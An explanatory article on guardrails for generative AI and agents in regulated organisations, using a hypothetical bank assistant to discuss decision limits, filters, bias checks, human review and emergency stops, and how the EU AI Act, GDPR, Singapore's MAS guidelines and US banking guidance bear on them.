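# Guardrails for Generative AI in Regulated Settings: Decision Limits, Filters, Bias Checks, Human Review and Emergency Stops

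## What guardrails are and why regulated organisations use them

Guardrails for generative AI are technical or procedural measures that constrain what an AI system does once an organisation is using it, or that catch and correct what it has done. Examples include a cap on the size of a refund, a filter that blocks abusive replies, and a member of staff who signs off a decision before it takes effect. Banks, hospitals, insurers, employers and public bodies use guardrails when they give generative AI work that the law regulates. These organisations are deployers, which means they use an AI system in their own work, whereas a provider builds or supplies it.

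### Generative models and agents

A generative model produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, from an input. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) contrasts this with the older AI that banks have used for years, which works on structured data and produces narrow outputs such as fraud alerts or risk scores. Chat assistants usually run on a large language model (LLM), a generative model that reads and writes text.

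An agent also takes actions. The term has no agreed definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies some common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. They act through tools, which are connections to other software that let them search a database, send an email or make a payment.

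Two properties determine how much an agent can do. The first is its action-space, the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow. The second is its autonomy, how far it decides its own steps without instructions or human approval. IMDA describes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that needs a person's approval for every action to one that a person only observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards. An agent can have a lot of one property and little of the other. For example, a research assistant that can plan its own work but only read files has high autonomy and a small action-space.

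A hypothetical bank has an LLM agent that handles 100,000 messages a day and does three jobs. It answers customers' questions, which produces only text. It issues refunds, which average £40 and move money. It also recommends which borrowers in difficulty should get payment relief, such as a pause in their instalments, and each recommendation feeds into a regulated decision about a person's credit.

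IMDA lists five types of harmful action that agents can take, and this assistant could take all of them. It could refund the wrong customer (an erroneous action) or issue a refund that bank policy reserves for a manager (an unauthorised action). It could recommend relief less often for one group of borrowers than for another in the same position (a biased action). It could also reveal one customer's balance to another (a data breach) or overwhelm the payment system with repeated requests (a system disruption).

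### Why the same question can get different answers

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually partly at random. Two runs on the same question can therefore differ at one word and go on to reach different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time.

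Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers repeatedly sent identical prompts at that setting to two small models from 2024. GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Part of the cause is that providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can be enough to swap them. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this batch effect as the main source of the problem, according to *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial uses. Providers may also replace a model with a newer version under the same name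 without telling anyone, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the batch effect by writing software that gives exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. This helps auditors reproduce an answer, but customers phrase the same question in different ways, and the 2026 drift measurements show that variation rises markedly when the wording changes. A perfectly repeatable model can also repeat a wrong answer. The Association of Banks in Singapore sensibly suggests temperature zero for summarising documents and generating code, but the setting does not guarantee a correct answer or even a stable one.

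An LLM can pass a test once and fail the same test later, which a conventional program normally won't do. Testing an LLM therefore gives a success rate, and the deployer has to plan for the failures.

### Why mistakes cost more in regulated work

Even if the bank's assistant gets only one in a thousand of its 100,000 daily messages wrong, it sends 100 wrong replies a day. A shoe shop could probably tolerate that, but in credit, diagnosis, hiring and benefits, the law attaches duties to the decision itself. A lender may have to give reasons for a refusal, for instance, and an employer must not discriminate. An error in these areas harms the person affected and may also put the organisation in breach of the law.

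IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely a failure is and how severe its effects would be. Severity depends, among other things, on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent handles sensitive data, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Staff can easily move a meeting that an agent put in the wrong slot, but undoing an action that has triggered further obligations, such as a contract, is much harder. In the bank's case, a borrower who should have had payment relief may miss several instalments before anyone spots the bad recommendation.

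An organisation remains responsible for an AI system it buys from someone else. Under guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued in October 2026, financial institutions are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). The guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027 (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026).

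Yet a deployer usually has little influence over how the provider trained the model. The Association of Banks in Singapore largely sets aside the early stages of development, including the gathering of training data, reasoning that model developers, not banks, control them. This seems to be a large part of why guardrails appeal to regulated organisations, which are liable for the whole system. Guardrails are the part they can build and change themselves.

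### What counts as a guardrail

The word has no settled meaning. At its narrowest, in *guardscope* (2026), a paper on runtime checks for agents, it covers only the screening of a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) uses "runtime guardrail" for any mechanism that allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action while the system is running, and expressly leaves out policy documents, organisational processes and later audit. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) takes in technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, from checks on data at the design stage to human oversight in operation. Widest of all is a list from Australia's government, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, whose first item asks an organisation to appoint an overall owner for its AI use, write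 an AI strategy and arrange training. (The department has since issued simpler guidance.)

Under a very wide definition that counts a strategy document as a guardrail, an organisation can have several guardrails and still have nothing that would stop a bad refund. The definition at the start of this section includes human procedures but requires that a measure affect what the deployed system does. It excludes three related activities.

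*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates research that trains an LLM to behave safely from research that builds guardrails around it. Training changes what the model tends to produce, while guardrails act on whatever it produces. A deployer can therefore add guardrails without changing the model.

Security overlaps more with guardrails. It protects systems and data from people with no right to them, so an attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message is a problem for both the security team and whoever runs the assistant. But the assistant can also refund the wrong customer without any attack, and the bank needs a guardrail for that too. Some measures are both security controls and guardrails, such as a permission that keeps the assistant out of the payroll database.

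General governance consists of committees, policies, staff training and inventories of AI systems. A bank uses it to decide who owns its refund assistant and how much risk to accept. Someone then has to turn the policy into a guardrail, which is a check that runs every time the assistant tries to pay a refund.

### Fixed rules and judging models

Guardrails can be deterministic or model-based. A deterministic control enforces fixed program logic and gives the same result for the same input. For example, if payment software checks only the amount of a refund and rejects any above a set limit, no wording in the conversation can change the outcome. A model-based control uses another AI model to judge an input, an output or an action. For example, a second LLM might score how likely each draft reply is to mislead the customer. The second model can make mistakes for the same reasons as the first.

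IMDA recommends deterministic controls where they are feasible, especially for riskier actions. It prefers blocking a tool outright to instructing the agent not to use it, because the model may not follow the instruction. It also accepts that some risks are hard to capture in fixed rules. A programmer can define "above £100" exactly but will struggle to define "harmful", which can take many forms. For such risks, a model-based control may be the most effective option. Where a control is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

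Real products often mix deterministic and model-based controls. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* lists several systems that aim for deterministic protection but still depend on an LLM. GuardAgent, for example, has an LLM write the checking code, and NeMo Guardrails runs a programmed sequence of checks, some of which use an LLM as a judge. A simple rule can have a similar weakness. Suppose the bank allows automatic refunds only for duplicate charges. If the payment software looks for the duplicate in the bank's own ledger, the control is fully deterministic. If it relies on the assistant to fill in the reason for the refund, the outcome depends on a model's guess even though the rule is fixed.

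Any control that sorts harmful cases from harmless ones can go wrong in two directions, and each has its own measure. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the check catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly blocks. Imagine a filter that reads 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful and 980 harmless. It blocks 18 of the harmful ones and 49 of the harmless ones:

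- true positive rate = 18 ÷ 20 = 90%
- false positive rate = 49 ÷ 980 = 5%

Nearly three-quarters of the messages the filter blocked (49 of 67) were harmless, even though both figures look respectable. This happens because harmless messages are far more common than harmful ones. The bank handles 100,000 mostly harmless messages a day, so each extra percentage point on the false positive rate blocks roughly 1,000 more customer messages a day by mistake.

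Reducing one of the two error rates usually increases the other. A model-based filter typically produces a score, and the deployer chooses the score at which it blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Deterministic controls make errors too. A rule that blocks the word "kill" will stop some threats, but it will also block a customer who asks to "kill" a direct debit.

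### Two published classifications

Two documents from Singapore provide the main existing schemes for classifying guardrails. One is a banking handbook dated May 2025, which the banks' association published on 24 March 2026, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's note *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Ten banks wrote the handbook from their experience with more than thirty uses of generative AI. It describes nine approaches, groups them by level and type, and roughly rates how complex each is to implement.

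| Approach | Level and type | What the bank does | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise governance and training | Enterprise | Sets policies and responsibilities, trains staff, assesses risk | Moderate |
| Filtering and control | System, technical | Limits what goes into the model and what comes out | Lower |
| Customised model design | System, technical | Alters the model or its architecture, for example by further training | Higher |
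| Red teaming | System, technical | Attacks its own system to find weaknesses | Moderate |
| Prompt design | System, technical | Gives the model standard instructions and examples | Lower |
| Monitoring and validation | System, process | Measures whether the model performs as intended | Moderate |
| Human-in-the-loop moderation | System, process | Has people check some or all outputs | Moderate |
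| User feedback and iterative improvement | System, process | Collects users' reports and acts on them | Lower |
| User transparency and consent | System, process | Tells users about the AI and its limits | Lower |

Enterprise-level guardrails apply across the whole organisation and to every use of generative AI. System-level guardrails apply to a particular system and are either technical or process-based. The handbook's nine approaches are ones that practitioners found applicable, but it includes no measurements of how well any of them works. The banks also left four risks to other committees or later work, including leaks of confidential data, an obvious concern for an assistant that talks to customers about their accounts. The Association of Banks in Singapore has since added a companion guide on how to validate guardrails, which its *AI & Data Management* page presents as a complement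 to the October 2026 MAS guidelines.

IMDA's framework, at version 1.5 since 20 May 2026, deals specifically with agents and highlights three types of control. Access controls limit what an agent may see, use or change. Guardrails monitor and constrain the agent's behaviour before, during or after it acts, for instance by detecting unsafe instructions or policy breaches. Human approvals require a person to review or approve certain actions. The framework treats logging and monitoring as a separate component.

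"Guardrail" therefore has a much broader meaning in the handbook than in the framework. The banks' association counts an employee's approval of a refund as a guardrail, while IMDA classes it as a human approval. The association also counts staff training, which falls outside all three of IMDA's control types. Two organisations can therefore both report having "guardrails in place" and mean almost entirely different things.

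Much of the difference probably comes from the systems each group had in mind. The handbook's two worked examples are summarising documents and generating code, where the main danger is a bad output. An agent with access to a payment system raises the earlier question of whether it should be able to make the payment at all. The handbook has no separate category for access controls, while IMDA lists them first.

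### Five kinds of guardrail and what each can prevent

For a deployer with a live system, the measures in both documents fall into five kinds. The table shows the closest category for each kind in the two classifications.

| Kind | What it does | In the banking handbook | In the agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision limits | Set which actions the system may take alone, up to what size, and which it must pass on or refuse | Partly filtering and control | Access controls, and the thresholds for human approvals |
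| Filters | Screen what goes into the model and what comes out | Filtering and control | Guardrails |
| Bias checks | Compare outcomes between groups of people | Monitoring and validation | No control type of its own |
| Human review | Lets a person change or reject an output or action | Human-in-the-loop moderation | Human approvals |
| Emergency stops | Halt the system or remove its power to act | Contingency plans within monitoring | Interventions within monitoring |

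The handbook's remaining approaches support these five guardrails. Red teaming tests whether the guardrails work, user feedback shows where they failed, and prompt design and customised models change how often they are needed.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) usefully asks which violations each kind of guardrail makes provably impossible and which it makes only unlikely.

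Of all the guardrails, decision limits come closest to making an action impossible. If every route to the payment system checks the amount, and the check has no bugs, the assistant cannot issue a refund above the cap. But the limit doesn't ensure that the permitted actions are correct. A hundred wrong refunds of £40 each can pass a cap on individual refunds and together cost £4,000. A limit on actions also doesn't restrict what the assistant writes. An assistant with no power to grant payment relief can still wrongly tell a borrower that there is no point in applying.

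Filters can stop a harmful message before it reaches anyone. A filter that matches a fixed pattern will always block a card number in the standard format but will miss the same number spelled out in words. A model-based filter may recognise both, but is not certain to recognise either. Filters also cannot detect faults that do not show in the text. For example, a filter cannot distinguish a courteous reply that gives the wrong deadline for a complaint from one that gives the right deadline, unless it can check the reply against the bank's rules.

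Bias checks examine many decisions together, perhaps several thousand, because one refusal of payment relief seldom shows whether the assistant treats two groups of borrowers differently. A check on test cases before launch can keep the bank from deploying a biased system, and a later check can prompt a correction. These checks cannot identify which borrowers were harmed or establish whether a gap between groups has a legitimate explanation.

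Human review is the only one of the five guardrails that applies a person's judgement to cases nobody foresaw. In principle, a reviewer can catch any error a competent person would notice. Whether reviewers do depends on their time, knowledge and attention, and on how well they resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Volume also limits how much people can review. At one minute per message, checking everything the bank's assistant handles would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts.

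Emergency stops limit how long a failure lasts. They don't address harm that came before the stop, and a person or an automatic threshold has to detect the problem first. Customers still need answers and refunds while a system is stopped, so both documents pair the stop with a fallback. For the Association of Banks in Singapore, this can be manual processing, a backup model or an older version of the same model.

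Few systems need all five guardrails at full strength. The association advises matching the guardrails to the risk, with a light touch for simple internal tools and possibly the full range for complex systems that face clients. It suggests that pointing a user to the right form may need only periodic human oversight, while approving reimbursements may need full human monitoring. It rates decisions such as loan underwriting as high risk. The bank's assistant handles tasks at all of these levels, sometimes within a single conversation. Strong guardrails also cost money, and the association accepts that if a bank cannot afford to run a particular use of generative AI responsibly, it should not run it at all.

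## What laws and supervisors require

The law backs some of these guardrails much more firmly than others. In the European Union, people can already ask for a human to step in when a computer alone has made an important decision about them. From December 2027, some AI systems there will also need bias checks, human oversight and a way to stop them. Singapore's central bank has told financial institutions what it expects, with deadlines in 2027 and 2028. In the United States, the banking agencies rewrote their main guidance on models in April 2026 and left out generative AI. None of these laws or guidelines sets a limit on how much an agent may refund without approval, so the hypothetical bank has to choose its own.

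### Laws, expectations and voluntary guidance

An organisation that breaks a binding law can face a fine or a claim in court. A supervisory expectation is weaker. The supervisor publishes its view of how a well-run firm behaves and examines firms with that view in mind. For example, departing from guidelines issued by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky a firm is.

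There is no penalty for not following voluntary guidance, such as IMDA's agent framework and the banking handbook, but a supervisor may well ask a bank why it ignored advice that ten other banks wrote.

### Europe's postponed high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including employment, education and credit assessment, as National Law Review notes. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

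The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July.

The legislators' main reason was that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready, and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

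The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are in use before the high-risk duties for them take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. If one unit is lawfully in use by then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

A lender could therefore launch a system in November 2027 and avoid the new duties for as long as it did not significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then put off improvements. It is also hard to say when an LLM system has changed "significantly". For example, an unannounced model update may alter how a product behaves even if nothing else about it changes.

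Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025, organisations have had a duty concerning their staff's understanding of AI, which the Omnibus softened. They must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee a particular level. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

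That ban is the closest the Act comes to requiring a filter, though it has little to do with a bank's refund assistant. If a system could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples in the explanatory part of the Omnibus include output controls, "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

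### Whether the bank is a provider or a deployer

Articles 10, 14 and 15 of the Act set requirements for providers of high-risk systems, while Article 26 applies to deployers. The same organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 26*, includes any body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name.

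A bank that buys a finished assistant and uses it is a deployer. If the bank builds an assistant on a rented LLM and brands it as its own, it is probably the assistant's provider, even though another company trained the model.

In that position the bank needs information that only the model's supplier has. Under the Omnibus, when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate closely, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. A bank should check for such a clause before it builds anything.

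Of the assistant's three jobs, answering questions and refunding £40 do not appear to be Annex III uses, but recommending payment relief might be. Annex III covers systems that evaluate an individual's creditworthiness, and a system that assesses which borrowers can keep up their repayments arguably does that. A cautious bank would treat this third job as high-risk and might run it as a separate system, so that the heavier duties don't apply to the whole assistant.

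### Bias and data: Articles 10 and 4a

Article 10 covers the data used to build and test a high-risk system. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

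The article sets no maximum gap between groups, and it covers data rather than decisions. A provider could examine its test cases carefully and still miss a bias that appears only with real borrowers. If a system is developed without training a model, the requirements apply only to the test data. A bank that only writes instructions for someone else's LLM might claim this lighter treatment, but the claim is open to dispute because the LLM itself was trained.

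To check whether the assistant treats ethnic groups differently, the bank needs to know its borrowers' ethnicity, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. In exceptional cases, the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

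The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation protects the data with strong security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation and limits on reuse.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- Nobody passes the data to another party.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
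- Its records explain why the use was strictly necessary.

Article 4a is in a chapter that is already in effect, so the bank can rely on it before the high-risk duties begin. It gives deployers only a permission, and the Omnibus expressly does not require them to run such checks.

### Human oversight and stopping: Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this task must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

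- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, but it does not require a person to approve every output. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, where in most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

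An agent can halt without reaching a "safe state". If the bank presses stop after the assistant has marked a refund as paid but before the payment system has sent the money, the customer has no refund and the ledger is wrong. To comply in substance, the bank would need a stop that completes or reverses transactions already under way.

The wording on automation bias is weaker. Article 14 requires that staff be able to stay aware of the bias, but it sets no test of whether they catch the system's mistakes. A provider could perhaps cite an on-screen warning and a training module as evidence of compliance, but the article leaves open the empirical question of whether either changes what reviewers do.

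### Accuracy, attacks and faults: Article 15

A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no minimum score. Providers must choose accuracy measures and declare the results in the instructions for use.

LLMs vary their answers, but the article requires consistent accuracy, which does not have to mean identical wording. An assistant whose replies vary but whose error rate stays at the declared level seems better placed to comply than one whose error rate doubles after an update.

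Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Providers must protect systems against attempts to manipulate them, including, where appropriate, inputs designed to make the model err. Providers can filter incoming messages, for example, but the Act leaves the choice of technique to them.

If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later decisions. In the bank's case, borrowers wrongly denied relief may fall behind on payments, and the system might then learn from their arrears that people like them are bad risks.

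### Duties of the organisation that uses the system: Article 26

Deployers have fewer duties. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk who can see that a recommendation is wrong but needs a manager's permission to reject it probably doesn't have enough authority.

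Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell workers and their representatives. Deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III must tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them, so they should tell borrowers that the assistant was involved in their case even if a member of staff made the final decision.

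Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Banks can satisfy the article's duty to monitor by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. That concession mentions only monitoring, so a bank would be wise to assume that it still has to suspend a dangerous system.

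National authorities will enforce these duties against most deployers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies.

### Decisions made solely by computer: GDPR Article 22

The oldest of these rules is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

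This is both a decision limit and a human review requirement. A £40 refund is probably too small to count as a significant decision. Payment relief is different because someone who is refused it may lose their home.

A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023 made it harder for the bank to argue that the assistant only makes recommendations and a member of staff decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. European data protection authorities had already said that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22. If the bank's staff accept nearly every recommendation, a borrower could argue that the assistant makes the decisions.

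Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, while Article 22 of the GDPR gives the affected person a right against the organisation that made the decision. That right doesn't depend on the AI Act's high-risk categories or its new dates.

### Hospitals and medical software

High-risk duties may reach a hospital in the EU later than a bank, because AI that falls under medical device law comes under Annex I, where those duties start in August 2028. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit duties that duplicate protections in existing product law, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Software used only for convenience or efficiency will not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

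In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice and does not have to rely primarily on the advice itself. Human review therefore helps determine whether the FDA's device rules apply. An LLM that recommends a treatment without giving reasons a doctor can check is unlikely to meet this condition. The exemption does not cover chatbots that advise patients directly.

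### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

MAS consulted on its guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. According to Xinhua, the four main expectations are that institutions strengthen oversight with clear accountability, manage AI risks across the life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk.

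Expectations about oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those about life-cycle controls and capability apply from 7 October 2028. Most guardrails that act on a live system seem to fall under the later date. A bank could therefore spend the first year on committees, responsibilities and an inventory of its AI, and have another year to bring its filters and human review up to standard. This order is sensible, since a bank can't control systems it doesn't know it has. But its assistant is already paying refunds, so leaving the controls until last would be unwise.

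MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agentic AI would be useful (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). In the meantime, firms can use a voluntary toolkit that a consortium of 24 financial and other organisations developed with MAS and published in March 2026.

### The gap in American banking guidance

American banks have long used statistical models, for example to score loan applicants, and in 2011 their supervisors issued guidance on how to test and control them. On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

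The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but KPMG (2026) explains that they can still criticise a bank whose inadequate risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law. Other laws also still apply, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars discrimination in lending whatever software a lender uses.

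According to a footnote quoted in the vendor Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls on any tool that the guidance does not cover. Generative AI is one such tool, so the agencies in effect expect banks to control it but have not told them how.

Oddly, the boundary also means the guidance might cover a bank's filter but not the LLM whose replies the filter checks. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and it excludes simple rule-based software. A fixed cap on refunds is therefore outside its scope, but a small statistical classifier that scores messages for abuse might qualify as a model.

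The agencies have said that they plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

State law adds to the uncertainty. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that would require deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to let people appeal decisions, with human review where feasible. In 2025, the legislature delayed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and arguments over its terms continued into 2026. Because summaries of the 2024 text are unreliable, a lender with borrowers in Colorado needs to check the current statute.

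### International sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices to help financial institutions adopt AI responsibly. The FSB cannot bind banks, but national supervisors often draw on its work. IMDA's *Response to Consultation* reproduces some of the FSB's questions, including whether the practices are comprehensive and clear enough. IMDA answered the opening questions by referring to its comments on AI agents, which suggests it thought agents were the part that needed the most work.

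### Legal force and dates

The table shows the position in December 2026. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

| Instrument | Force | Applies from | Guardrails it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | 25 May 2018 | Decision limits and human review, for significant decisions made solely by computer |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Binding conditions on an optional activity | 27 July 2026 | Bias checks that need sensitive data |
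| AI Act, ban on abusive intimate images | Binding | 2 December 2026 | Filters and other safeguards, for providers |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding | High-risk dates | Bias checks on data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding | High-risk dates | Human review and emergency stops |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding | High-risk dates | Protection against faults and attacks, which may include filters |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding | High-risk dates | Human review, monitoring and suspension by deployers |
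| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectation | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 | Oversight first, then controls across the life cycle |
| US model-risk guidance | Guidance without enforceable standards | 17 April 2026 | None specifically for generative or agentic AI |
| FSB sound practices | Non-binding, under consultation | No date | General good practice |
| IMDA framework and banking handbook | Voluntary | Already published | All five kinds, between them |

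### Principles or specific rules

Regulators disagree about how detailed their rules on these guardrails should be. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) prefers principles to detailed rules. Its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, argues that principles let institutions manage risk proportionately as AI evolves, Fintech News Singapore reports. SAFR is a proposed framework for controlling AI agents' actions, and MAS has so far declined to commit to making it compulsory.

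One argument for principles is that the technology changes fast. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 would probably have focused on offensive replies and been of little use for an agent that makes payments. Firms also differ, and the OCC observes that a practice that works well at one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities and financial firms in Asia, strongly supported the aims of the MAS draft, but industry support is weaker evidence because firms have an interest in rules that leave them room to choose.

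The EU's AI Act set a date for detailed duties to take effect, but the standards arrived late and the EU had to change the law. The EU acknowledges in the Omnibus that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

A common objection to principles is that they may not tell a firm what to do. American Banker complains that the US guidance leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, on their own. It also cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth is less alarming than it looks, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and the 2021 count must have been small. The complaint about the guidance is still fair, because if a supervisor judges a bank's controls only after something has gone wrong, the bank learns the standard too late to protect itself or its customers.

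Specific rules are also easier to check. An inspector can quickly establish whether a bank has kept six months of logs, but deciding whether its oversight is "proportionate" takes longer and depends on the inspector's judgment. Specific rules also help the public, because a borrower can invoke Article 22 without knowing the bank's risk policy. Some regulators already impose specific duties in other areas. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and several jurisdictions require kill switches for automated trading.

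A firm can obey a specific rule and still miss its purpose. It can install a stop button that no one has practised using, or appoint a reviewer who has four seconds for each case. Detailed rules can also give firms a reason to design products around a legal definition. The AI Act's treatment of older systems, for example, rewards a company for leaving its design unchanged.

The two approaches are closer in practice than in theory. The AI Act often uses flexible words such as "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "proportionate", and relies on technical standards to specify what they mean. Singapore's principles come with an industry toolkit. Both approaches need someone to write the detail, and they differ mainly in who writes it and whether firms have to follow it. In the United States, each bank currently works out the detail for generative AI itself.

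Nobody can yet compare the results, because neither the EU's high-risk duties nor the MAS guidelines have started to apply. A mixture seems the most promising approach. Regulators could require every deployer of a risky system to have a few things that an inspector can verify: logs, a tested way to stop the system, and a route to a person with the power to change a decision. They could let the organisation choose its filter or the size of a refund cap, but require evidence that its choice works.

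## Limits on what the system may decide and do

The hypothetical bank has to choose its own refund cap, which is one of several decision limits it needs. It could bar the assistant from discussing investments, block its access to the payroll database, require it to follow a set procedure before each refund, and limit refunds to £100 each and £10,000 a day in total. Each rule restricts something different, so a strict rule of one kind does not make up for the lack of another.

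### Five things to limit

| What the limit restricts | Example at the bank | Usual way to enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | No investment advice | A model that classifies topics, or a menu of approved answers | Wording close to the boundary |
| Action-space | May read balances but not change addresses | Permissions on tools and data | Misuse of the permitted tools |
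| Autonomy | Must find a duplicate charge before paying a refund | A fixed workflow, or human approval | Mistakes within a step |
| Size per action | No refund above £100 | A check in the payment software | Large numbers of small refunds |
| Total over time | No more than £10,000 of refunds a day | A running total in the payment software | Losses that recur every day |

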